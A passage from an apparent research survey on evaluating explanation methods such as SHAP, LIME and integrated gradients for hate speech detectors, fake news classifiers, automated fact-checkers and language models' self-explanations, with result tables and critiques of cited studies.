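| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

In English, attention was the most plausible method, LIME the least plausible, and integrated gradients the most faithful. In Hinglish, LIME was the most plausible, while input-times-gradient was the least plausible and the most faithful. These rankings use a fixed number of top-scoring words. When Qureshi and colleagues highlighted all words above a threshold, the faithfulness score of integrated gradients in Hinglish doubled to 0.82, the highest of any method. The two scores are not directly comparable, because a threshold can select more words, and deleting more words tends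 to lower the classifier's confidence further.

The study supports fewer conclusions about language than its layout suggests. Each row of results comes from a different classifier, because the researchers used the same method for the training penalty and for the explanation. The English classifiers are based on RoBERTa and the Hinglish ones on its multilingual version, and the best penalty was 100 times stronger in English. The study reports no explanation scores for classifiers trained without the penalty, so the results cannot show that the penalty improved explanations. The appendix describes attention as the most plausible method on both datasets, which contradicts the Hinglish figures in the main table.

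### When annotators disagree

Human rationales are an uncertain standard for hate speech because annotators often disagree. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between two annotators' rationales as the number of words both marked divided by the number that either marked. The overlap was 0.35 for HateXplain but 0.67 for HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments about politicians.

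One HateXplain post attacks supporters of immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech, while the third called it offensive and was the only one to mark the word "idiot". A majority rationale leaves that word out, so an explanation that highlights it scores lower on plausibility, even though it fits one annotator's reading. Muscato and colleagues therefore compared majority, or "hard", rationales with "soft" ones, which weight each word by the share of annotators who marked it. They trained models to match attention weights to one type or the other. The hard model labelled the post hate speech and highlighted six words. The soft model gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and "hate speech" 0.3, and highlighted nine words, including "idiot".

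Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer rationales generally improve scores, but their results vary by dataset. For one kind of model, the best soft version raised word-level F1 from 0.65 to 0.68 on HateXplain but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.66 on HateBRXplain, where annotators agree more. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The labels are also open to doubt. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a classifier that disagreed with 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test labels. Two researchers reviewed these cases and considered 335 of the labels problematic, such as "normal" for posts that insulted a group. They didn't review the cases where the classifier and label agreed, so the total could be higher. Studies that explain only "correct" predictions use these labels to decide which texts to include.

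Muscato and colleagues also calculated how their measures correlate across about ten model configurations per dataset. The soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency weaken each word in proportion to its score instead of deleting it.

| Measures compared | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | −0.52 | −0.74 |
| Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency | −0.67 | −0.90 |
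| Comprehensiveness and its soft version | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Sufficiency and its soft version | −0.46 | −0.21 |
| PR-AUC (plausibility) and soft sufficiency | 0.57 | −0.11 |

Lower sufficiency is better, so the negative correlations in the first two rows mean that configurations that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other. The paper mistakenly interprets these correlations as a trade-off. The greater problem is that the hard and soft versions of the same measure hardly agree, and for sufficiency they even point in opposite directions. On HateXplain, the configurations with more plausible attention weights also tended to have worse soft sufficiency. With ten configurations, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in size to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so most of these figures are only suggestive.

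### Separating the causes

Results may depend on whether the evidence for a label lies in a few words. If a single slur determines the label, an attribution can point to it, and deleting it will probably change the prediction. Other posts have no such word. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate the explanation for a post that mocked girls for joining the Boy Scouts by suggesting they could bring the boys sandwiches. The highlighted words included "joining", "bring", "real" and "women", none of them offensive alone, and the plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. Misinformation can be harder still, because a false claim need not contain any suspicious word. Edin and colleagues showed with artificial models that redundancy alone can change deletion scores, but none of the comparisons on real tasks varied only the spread of evidence.

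There is better evidence that the way a model is trained affects how faithful its explanations are. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a legal version of BERT to predict which human rights articles a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved. They then repeated the training with the same data, model and random seeds, but added a penalty, intended to reduce stereotyping, that pushed the internal representations of opposite words apart. Over five runs, the F1 score changed little, from 0.670 to 0.656, while SHAP's sufficiency for the top 5 per cent of tokens worsened from 0.128 to 0.170. Pairing the words at random had almost the same effect, so the cause was this type of penalty and not its connection with stereotypes.

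Training therefore changed the score, but perhaps not the quality of the explanations. For the original model, sufficiency was 0.129 with 1 per cent of the tokens kept and 0.128 with 10 per cent. Since keeping ten times as many tokens barely changed the score, it probably depends mainly on how the model reacts to text that is almost entirely mask tokens, and the penalty may have changed that reaction. El Kacemi and colleagues found no clear change in comprehensiveness.

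Plausibility also varies between models on the same posts. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), explanations for hate speech labels agreed with people least for BERT, more for RoBERTa and most for a RoBERTa model with fairness training. The order was the same with gradients and SHAP. The fairness-trained model was also 8.9 percentage points more accurate than BERT, and a more accurate classifier may rely more on the words that people consider relevant. Agreement does not always rise with accuracy, however. In Atanasova and colleagues' study, the CNN had the highest agreement on tweets but classified them less well than BERT.

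The choice of measure is the easiest cause to isolate, because researchers can score the same attributions with more than one measure. On SST-2, LIME-LLM ranks first of five methods by AUROC but third by PR-AUC, with the same task, classifier and explanations in both rankings.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the task. Atanasova and colleagues come closest. They used the same methods, model types and measures on every dataset and trained each model five times, but text length and the amount of training data changed with the task. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues kept BERT and the explanation methods constant but measured only plausibility, on few texts. Qureshi and colleagues changed the language, the classifier and the strength of the penalty together.

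A stricter test would use the same texts for two different tasks. HateXplain would allow this, because annotators also recorded which community each post targets. Researchers could train the same type of model separately to recognise hate speech and to identify the target, then compare each explanation method with random scores on both tasks. Text length would be the same for both, and a deletion test would not need human rationales.

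## Explaining fake news classifiers and automated fact-checkers

Programs that look for misinformation come in two kinds. A fake news classifier labels an article from its wording alone, so an attribution can only score words in the article. An automated fact-checker takes a single claim, retrieves evidence such as sentences from Wikipedia, and uses a component called a verifier to decide whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. An attribution for the verifier can also show which piece of evidence changed the verdict.

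### Labels that belong to the publisher

Fake news classifiers need many labelled articles, and checking each one by hand is slow. *NELA-GT-2019* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2020) therefore labels news sources instead. The dataset contains 1.12 million articles that 260 sources published in 2019. Each article gets the label of its source, so an accurate football report on a conspiracy site is labelled unreliable. Gruppi and colleagues collected ratings from seven organisations but computed the overall label from only one, the website Media Bias/Fact Check. A source counts as unreliable if the website lists it as a conspiracy or pseudoscience site or rates its factual reporting "low" or "very low", and as reliable if the rating is "high" or "very high".

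Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022), in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, examined what classifiers learn from these labels. They left out sources with mixed ratings and split the remaining articles in two ways. In the random split, the same source could appear in both the training and test articles. In the disjoint split, a design taken from *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021), every test article came from a source absent from training. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller, faster version of BERT, and a logistic regression model, which gives each word or short phrase a fixed weight that people can inspect.

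| Classifier | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, disjoint split | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.8% | 74.5% | 9.3 |
| DistilBERT | 91.3% | 75.4% | 15.9 |

DistilBERT's lead over the simpler model almost disappeared on articles from new sources, where it missed 35 per cent of the unreliable ones. Bašić and colleagues conclude that both classifiers had partly learned to recognise publishers. New sources may also cover different subjects, so style may not explain the whole drop in performance. Both classifiers still did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had learned something that carries over to other publishers, though this could be a style that unreliable sites share.

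The problem is more extreme in ISOT, another widely used collection. Its 21,417 real articles all come from Reuters, while its 23,481 fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the name Reuters in 99.21 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. A classifier given only each article's subject category had a perfect F1 score, because the real and fake articles share no categories.

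Verma then removed the categories, the agency's name and 6,251 duplicate articles, and the F1 score of a linear classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. It was still 0.926 without the 1,000 highest-weighted words, and 543 labelled articles were enough to reach 0.933. The differences between the two groups of publishers are spread over so many words that no short list contains them all.

The classifiers did much worse outside the ISOT collection. Verma tested them on LIAR, a set of short statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and their AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely above chance. The change from whole articles to single statements may explain part of this drop, but performance also fell within ISOT when the training and test articles covered different subjects. After Verma adjusted for the different proportions of real and fake news, the linear classifier's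 F1 score was 0.943 and DistilBERT's was 0.689. DistilBERT had scored 0.9995 on validation articles about the same subjects as its training data, so the usual evaluation did not reveal this weakness.

### Checking SHAP against known weights

Bašić and colleagues checked SHAP's results for a logistic regression model against the model's own weights. They computed SHAP scores for every article, averaged the absolute scores for each word or phrase, and compared the resulting ranking with a ranking by weight.

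The two lists shared at most 59 per cent of their entries, in the top 17, and the overlap settled between 35 and 40 per cent for lists longer than 46. The model's 50 largest weights included the outlet names "ap" (7th), "natural news" (9th), "breitbart" (30th) and "cnn" (43rd), none of which made SHAP's top 50. SHAP ranked "tass", a Russian news agency, 30th, although it was 3rd by weight. Of the 32 entries that only SHAP placed in its top 50, 20 consisted of function words, which have a grammatical role but little meaning of their own. One was "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP misses the bias towards sources and may not be suitable for text.

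This conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because a weight and an average SHAP score measure different things. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight, $x_i$ the feature's value in this article and $\bar{x}_i$ its average over all articles. In logistic regression the formula applies to the log-odds, the quantity that the model converts into a probability. The values here are TF-IDF scores, which are higher for words that are frequent in the article and rare in the collection. A rare word can have a large weight and still contribute almost nothing to most articles, as these invented numbers show:

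| | "ap" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8 | 1 |
| Value | 0.1 in 2% of articles, otherwise 0 | 0.2 in half the articles, 0.4 in the rest |
| Average absolute SHAP score | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Absolute SHAP score in an article containing "ap" | 0.78 | 0.10 |

Averaged over the collection, "the" scores three times as high as "ap", although its weight is only an eighth as large. In an article that contains "ap", SHAP correctly gives that word by far the higher score. Averaging could therefore explain why the outlet names are missing, even if every individual explanation was accurate. The practical warning still holds, since a developer who read only the averaged list would not have noticed that the model relied on publishers' names.

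Bašić and colleagues also noticed that SHAP sometimes gave the same word as the top reason for "reliable" in one article and for "unreliable" in another. This can happen even in a model with fixed weights, although they call it impossible. A word's SHAP score changes sign when the word's value falls below its average. In the table, "the" has an average value of 0.3, so it counts towards one class at 0.4 and the other at 0.2.

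### Faithful explanations with meaningless words

DistilBERT has no list of weights to compare explanations with, so Bašić and colleagues inspected several dozen of its SHAP explanations by eye. Function words were prominent, in phrases such as "and then after that I". Punctuation marks were more common in explanations of wrong predictions, and in one article they made up ten of the 20 highest-scoring tokens. In a report on figure skating, the word "skating" counted towards "unreliable" in the headline and towards "reliable" in the first sentence. The researchers thought this implausible because the contexts were so similar.

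These explanations could be faithful even if they look wrong to someone who expects reasons for doubting an article. The training labels record who published each article, and publishers differ in punctuation, stock phrases and how often they use common words. If DistilBERT classified articles by these features, a faithful explanation would have to list them, as it had to list the exclamation marks in the film review.

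Odd words in an attribution don't prove that it is faithful. An evaluator could test this by rewriting articles in another publisher's style without changing their claims, then checking whether the label changes and whether the attribution had highlighted the altered words. Even a faithful attribution may be hard to use. If the classifier relies on small differences in thousands of words, as in Verma's results, each word gets a tiny score and any short rationale omits most of what determined the label.

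### SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients on two networks

In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) compared three explanation methods on an LSTM and a CNN, both trained on ISOT. They replaced the highest-scoring words with padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. They measured comprehensiveness, sufficiency, the average loss of probability as they removed the top words one at a time, and the number of words they had to remove before the label changed.

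| Network and method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is better) | Average loss | Words to change the label | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SHAP | **0.086** | **0.491** | **0.473** | **9.5** | 4.7 |
| LSTM, LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 | 9.7 | **4.4** |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 | 9.9 | 24.3 |
| CNN, SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
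| CNN, LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| CNN, integrated gradients | **0.287** | **0.201** | **0.650** | **4.8** | **0.2** |

SHAP scored best on all four quality measures for the LSTM, and integrated gradients scored best for the CNN. Siwek and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every network, which agrees with what Atanasova and colleagues found on other tasks. They also advise against comparing scores between the two networks and warn that padding may distort the LSTM's behaviour in particular, because an LSTM carries information forward from word to word.

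The differences within the LSTM are too small to support much of a ranking. Sufficiency ranges only from 0.491 to 0.508, and the study reports neither results for a random explanation nor any measure of variation. The average numbers of words are all whole multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests a sample of about 60 articles. SHAP used only 100 altered texts per article, compared with about 1,000 for LIME, which may explain its weaker results on the CNN.

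Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. Under its formulas, comprehensiveness is the last of the losses in the average, provided that both measures remove the same number of words. For SHAP on the LSTM, however, the average loss is 0.473 and comprehensiveness is 0.086. Either the probability fell steeply and then recovered as more words were removed, or the two measures used different settings. The formulas also use the probability of real news instead of the probability of the predicted class. Applied literally to a fake article, they would give a good explanation a negative comprehensiveness score, because removing the evidence of fakery makes the article look more genuine.

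Siwek and colleagues illustrate integrated gradients with an article that collects Donald Trump's tweets. Its opening still includes a standard notice that Reuters has not edited or verified the statements. In ISOT, the word "reuters" almost perfectly predicts the label, so for a network trained on that dataset, an attribution could score very well on every deletion measure by highlighting this word. The explanation would be faithful, but the classifier would have learned to recognise one news agency, and none of the four measures would reveal that problem.

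### A claim of faithfulness without a test

Patel, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) describe their LIME and SHAP explanations as faithful in *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability*, but the paper contains no test of faithfulness. They fine-tuned DistilBERT and RoBERTa on short texts about COVID-19 and on celebrity news, and reported 97.7 per cent accuracy for DistilBERT on the COVID-19 texts. They also measured precision, recall, F1, AUROC, training time and speed, but did not delete the highlighted words, compare the attributions with random ones or plant a shortcut.

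Patel and colleagues offer two observations in support of the explanations. First, adding LIME and SHAP did not reduce the classifier's accuracy, but this is true of any post hoc method and would be true of random highlighting. Second, both methods gave high scores to words such as "vaccine", "hoax" and "fake", which the researchers take as a sign that the system's decisions are reliable.

Agreement between LIME and SHAP is weak evidence because both methods depend on how the classifier reacts to missing words, so both can be wrong in the same way. The comparison is also between LIME scores for single texts and SHAP scores for the whole dataset, which need not match even if both are correct. The words that both methods highlight are the ones most people would expect, so the overlap mainly shows that the explanations are plausible.

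The speed measurements also exclude the time needed to generate explanations. DistilBERT processed about 72 texts per second, which Patel and colleagues present as fast enough for real-time use. At that rate, a LIME explanation based on 1,000 altered texts would take about 14 seconds.

### Scoring pieces of evidence

Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, adapted LIME and SHAP to verifiers by treating each piece of evidence as one feature. A piece can be a sentence, a table cell, or a question with its answer. The explanation method removes different subsets of the evidence, always keeps the claim, and records the verifier's output each time. It then approximates the verdict's probability as

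$$\text{prediction} \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(s_i),$$

where $\phi(s_i)$ is the contribution of evidence piece $s_i$ and $\phi_0$ is the part that no piece of evidence accounts for. Bussotti and colleagues call $\phi_0$ the claim/baseline component.

For example, suppose a verifier checks the claim "The bridge opened in 1932". Sentence A gives the opening year as 1936, and sentence B describes the paint. The table shows invented probabilities that two verifiers assign to "refutes", with the resulting Shapley values.

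| | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with no evidence | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| With A only | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| With B only | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| With both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Contribution of A | 0.675 | 0.08 |
| Contribution of B | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| Claim/baseline component | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Both verifiers refute the claim with the same probability, and both attributions rank A above B. But Verifier 1 depends on A, whereas Verifier 2 would have refuted the claim without any evidence. A display that highlighted only the most important sentence would look the same for both.

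Removing whole sentences also leaves more natural text than removing single words. A verifier normally receives incomplete evidence, because retrieval often misses something, so most of the altered inputs resemble those it receives in use. An input with no evidence may still be unlike those, and the baseline depends on that input.

### Four datasets and five verifiers

Bussotti and colleagues used four datasets in which people had identified the evidence needed for each claim. They mixed this evidence with irrelevant material, which they call noise.

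| Dataset | Claims | Evidence | Source of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | complex claims about Wikipedia content | Wikipedia sentences and table cells | a retrieval program's results |
| SciFact | scientific claims written by experts | sentences from scientific papers | up to 20 sentences from other abstracts |
| FM2 | claims that players of an online game wrote to be hard to check | Wikipedia sentences | sentences the player had not used |
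| AVeriTeC | real-world claims | questions with answers from the web | an average of 5.5 less relevant questions and answers |

The retrieval program for FEVEROUS found only 36 per cent of the necessary evidence, and only 7 per cent of what it returned was relevant. The researchers used two versions of FEVEROUS, one with the label "not enough information" and one without, so they report results for five sets.

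Bussotti and colleagues tested five verifiers. RoBERTa was fine-tuned to judge claims, and GFCE, based on DistilBERT, had been trained to judge claims and explain its verdicts at the same time. The other three were the language models LLaMA 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received the claim and evidence in a prompt. LIME and SHAP need hundreds of runs per claim, so they were applied only to RoBERTa, GFCE and LLaMA, with 500 altered inputs for the first two and 100 for LLaMA. Bussotti and colleagues therefore treat the LLaMA results as a rough indication.

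To see whether the attributions could separate useful evidence from noise, the researchers used 100 training claims to choose a cut-off score, then applied it to the test claims. SHAP was more accurate than LIME in 62 per cent of the comparisons. On GFCE, the post hoc methods did better than the model's own explanation component in 13 of 15 comparisons. Noise was easier to recognise than useful evidence. In a further test with RoBERTa on FEVEROUS, LIME and SHAP did better than integrated gradients, whose word scores the researchers had averaged over each piece of evidence.

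This test measures plausibility, because it compares the attributions with human judgements of relevance. The results also depend on the cut-off, as Bussotti and colleagues acknowledge. Useful evidence had little influence on GFCE's verdicts, contributing at most 0.2 to "supports" and "refutes", so GFCE resembled Verifier 2 in the example. A good score can therefore mislead, because GFCE's attributions could still pick out much of the relevant evidence.

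### Evidence or internal knowledge

A verifier can reach a verdict without using the evidence. It may have learned the relevant fact during training, it may have learned that claims with a certain wording are usually false, or it may favour one label. A large claim/baseline component shows that the evidence explains little of the verdict, but not which of these causes is responsible. Bussotti and colleagues warn against reading this component as the effect of the claim alone. Varying the claim while withholding all evidence would help, since a verifier that relies only on a default label would give every claim the same output. This test would not distinguish a learned fact from a reaction to the claim's wording.

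On FEVEROUS without the third label, most of the contribution to RoBERTa's "refuted" verdicts came from useful evidence, while for its "supported" verdicts only the baseline was clearly different from zero. Bussotti and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa labelled a claim as supported whenever it found no evidence against it. The training data could encourage this, because retrieval had missed most of the necessary evidence and so many "supported" claims came without the evidence that supported them.

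On AVeriTeC, the baseline dominated RoBERTa's verdicts for every label, and GFCE behaved similarly. Evidence had a larger role in LLaMA's verdicts, and at least one piece usually contributed substantially, even though a model with 70 billion parameters might have learned enough in training to do without it. Bussotti and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using the supplied text, while smaller models trained for the task are more likely to learn shortcuts. The comparison is tentative because it used few altered inputs, and the models also differ in how they were built and trained. For most claims, one or a few pieces of evidence accounted for most of the total contribution.

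### When there is not enough information

The verdict "not enough information" is correct when the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. An attribution can only score the text that is present, not the missing evidence that explains this verdict, so one would expect a large baseline and small contributions from all the evidence. Bussotti and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The claim/baseline component was stronger than for the other verdicts, and useful evidence and noise contributed about equally.

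RoBERTa and GFCE departed from it on AVeriTeC, where a single piece of evidence often contributed heavily to "not enough information". Bussotti and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifiers had not learned what the label means, probably because it was rare in the training data. Some of these cases may be legitimate. For example, a sentence that reveals a second person with the same name can make a claim harder to decide. But such sentences are unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

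A system that withholds or flags outputs without a clear explanation would have trouble with verdicts of "not enough information". It would reject many correct ones, because no piece of evidence stands out, and accept some doubtful ones, where one piece does. Such a system needs a separate rule for this label, such as checking that the verdict changes when someone supplies the missing evidence.

Bussotti and colleagues also left out AVeriTeC claims with conflicting or selectively chosen evidence, about 6.5 per cent of the data, because none of their verifiers could assign that label. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how attributions behave when sources disagree. In these cases, large contributions with opposite signs might cancel out and leave an uncertain verdict.

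### Whether explanations help readers

In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) tested how explanations affect readers' judgements. They showed 12 political headlines, half of them true, to 180 people in the United States, in six groups of 30. Each headline came with an automated verdict. One group saw only the verdict. The other five also saw an explanation in the style of LIME, SHAP or attention weights, a selection of social media comments, or excerpts from news articles, with one type per group.

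The participants rated each headline on a four-point scale from false to true. The researchers converted these ratings into scores for agreement with the verdict, where 4 means full agreement.

| Explanation | Average agreement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 0.57 |
| SHAP | 3.49 | 0.44 |
| Attention | 3.21 | 0.53 |
| News excerpts | 3.31 | 0.41 |

Only SHAP raised agreement significantly compared with the group that saw no explanations. Judgements also varied less among people who saw SHAP or LIME, which Lim and Perrault interpret as a sign that these people relied on the explanations. None of the explanations significantly affected people's willingness to share the headlines.

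All the explanations were mock-ups made without a classifier. The SHAP, LIME and attention displays used the same invented word scores, so the difference between 3.49 and 3.21 came from the presentation. SHAP and LIME used two colours to show which words counted for and against a headline, while the attention display used one. An explanation can therefore persuade people without being faithful to a classifier. Every verdict was correct, so the experiment also can't show whether readers would have noticed a wrong one.

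In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 participants each judge eight claims with the help of a language model's verdicts, half of which were wrong. Participants could rely on the verdict or ask for more research, and could open two documents containing the evidence. One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

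| Explanation | Relied on correct verdicts | Relied on wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people relied on the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. However, those without an explanation were more likely to open every document. Participants said they used the evidence in 68 per cent of their decisions, more than any other source of information. The evidence was available in the same window, whereas in earlier studies that provided only links, few people opened them. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, which led some participants to treat statistics as a sign of credibility.

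Readers' politics also affect how credible they find a fact-checker. *Can professional or AI fact checking protect trust in journalism* (2026) reports an experiment with 526 people in which information about how a fact-check was done narrowed this partisan gap.

*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of explanation that fake news classifiers and fact-checkers can offer. A team led by researchers at Pennsylvania State University showed 291 American adults simulated social media posts and attributed the fact-checks to either an AI system or people. Some participants saw a reference to information that contradicted the post, some saw a note about suspicious wording, and some saw no explanation.

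People understood explanations based on evidence better than those based on wording. They also preferred some explanation to none, according to the university's account of the study, *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026). However, Liao and colleagues found that explanations based on evidence were more likely to remind people that an algorithm lacks human judgement, which lowered trust, while the belief that machines are objective and precise raised it. People trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. They considered AI better at spotting suspicious wording and people better at comparing several sources, so they had most confidence in AI for checks of wording, which in the news datasets often identify the publisher.

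## When language models explain their own labels

A large language model can sort texts into classes without special training if a user names the classes in a prompt. Three of the fact-checking verifiers worked this way. The user can also ask the model why it chose a label, and the answer is called a self-explanation. A self-explanation takes only one more prompt and usually reads well, but it can be plausible without being faithful.

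### Labelling the altered text in a new session

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed a consistency check that needs only the model's answers. The same three researchers had developed masked fine-tuning, which doesn't transfer to models of this kind. The new check also works when a company offers access to a model without revealing its probabilities. It has three steps, each in a separate chat session:

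1. The model labels the text. For film reviews it can answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown".
2. The model explains the label in one of three forms. It can list the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment, return the text with those words blacked out, or write a counterfactual, which is a version of the text with as few changes as possible that should get the opposite label.
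3. The model answers the question from the first step again, this time for the altered text. If the explanation was a list, a program first blacks out the listed words.

A counterfactual passes if the model now gives the opposite label. A list or a blacked-out text passes if the model can no longer classify the sentiment. The last step needs a new session because an earlier request for a positive review in the same conversation might be enough to make the model answer "positive".

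One of the test reviews calls a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time", and complains about its American look and Ned's Irish accent. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, labelled the review negative. When the researchers asked for a positive version with as few edits as possible, the model wrote an almost entirely new paragraph that praised the film as thrilling and "a must-see". The explanation passed because the model labelled this paragraph positive in the new session. But the result mainly shows that Llama 2 can write a positive review of a film about Ned Kelly, and doesn't reveal which words made the original negative.

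A different wording of the request produced an edit closer to the original. Llama 2 changed "awful" to "fantastic" and "worst" to "best", but it also changed "important" to "unimportant" and swapped Australia and America. This edit also passed, but some of the changes were probably irrelevant. Undoing them one at a time would show which the new label depended on.

The comprehensiveness test is stricter for a list of words, because the model must no longer give the same label once those words are removed. Suppose the model had listed only "awful" and "worst". With both words blacked out, the complaints about the setting and the accent would remain, and the model might still answer "negative". The list would then fail because the rest of the review supports the same label, even if these two words mattered most.

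Madsen and colleagues tested five models from 2023 on IMDB film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions about short passages (bAbI-1 and MCTest), and RTE, in which the model decides whether one passage follows from another. They used only texts that the model had labelled correctly. On film reviews, the most faithful explanations were counterfactuals for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blacked-out texts for the larger Falcon model. Faithfulness also depended on the task, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's counterfactuals passed reliably only on film reviews and its word lists only on RTE and bAbI-1. Only two words in a bAbI-1 passage normally matter, a person and a place, so a complete list is easy to give.

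Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2. The researchers concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general. They also noted that a failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one, because another prompt might have produced a faithful explanation.

### Newer models and easy counterfactuals

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the counterfactual check with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. It used the film reviews and the e-SNLI sentence pairs from ERASER, with two possible labels for each. For seven of the models, the table gives the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's label with the basic prompt.

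| Model and parameters | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 3% | 22% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 44% | 21% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80% | 65% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Across all their experiments, each doubling in model size came with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured the share of edits that fell within passages people had marked as evidence. This share also grew with model size, reaching 54 per cent for the largest Qwen model on film reviews with the basic prompt. They conclude that stronger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions.

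A simpler explanation is that stronger models are better writers. Turning a negative review into a positive one requires no information about how the model assigns labels, as the Ned Kelly example shows. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between changing the label and keeping the edit small. Without extra prompting, the models wrote counterfactuals that changed the label in trivial ways, and they did not try to predict their own response to the edited text. Prompting them to do so did not significantly improve the results.

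Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that had the model first list the important words and then edit only those. The edits became smaller and agreed better with the human rationales in most settings. They describe this prompt as lowering faithfulness, but their results are mixed. Averaged over all models and both tasks, 63 per cent of these counterfactuals changed the label, compared with 62 per cent with the basic prompt, but the rate fell for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.

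A label may also change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to an identical prompt, and that even removing a comma can change the output. Kalyvas and colleagues turned off random sampling, which addresses the first problem but not the second. An evaluator could relabel the original text several times with harmless changes, such as an extra space, and count a counterfactual as a pass only if the label is stable across these runs.

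Other researchers test the factors that a model names, without asking it to rewrite anything. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models on artificial inputs for two tasks, recommending advisors and monitoring prompts. For each of a model's top three factors, it measures necessity (whether the output changes when the factor changes) and sufficiency (whether the output stays the same when the factor is preserved). Necessity scores fell from the first-named factor to the third, whether the researchers substituted a contrasting value or left a blank. Stronger changes gave higher scores, so the size of a score depends on the change, as it does for deletion scores.

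### Whether an explanation is enough

ERASER's sufficiency measure keeps the rationale and deletes the rest of the text. This doesn't work for a written explanation such as "the reviewer disliked the accent", which may not contain any words from the review. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends the idea by considering other texts that could have the same explanation. If the explanation contains all the information behind the label, the model should treat those texts as it treated the original.

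Their measure is called SCSuff, for self-consistent sufficiency. The model labels a text $x$ and writes an explanation $e$. It then receives the explanation and writes alternative texts $x'$ that would fit it. Finally it labels the alternatives, and the researchers compare the two sets of outputs. The explanation is sufficient if, for every label $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{x'} q(x' \mid e)\,p(y \mid x'),$$

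where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a label and $q(x' \mid e)$ is the probability that it writes the text $x'$ when given the explanation.

Suppose a model gives the Ned Kelly review a 0.98 probability of being negative and explains that the reviewer disliked the accent. It then writes four other reviews that criticise an accent, and gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.25. The average is 0.60, far below 0.98, so disliking the accent is not enough to explain the label.

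The result depends on which alternative texts the evaluator considers. Nguyen and colleagues proved that an explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of texts and insufficient for another, unless every text that fits the explanation gets the same output. "The review contains the word 'awful'" may be sufficient in a collection where "awful" always describes the film, but not in one that includes "an awful lot of fun". They therefore have the model write the alternatives itself, based on how it interprets the explanation.

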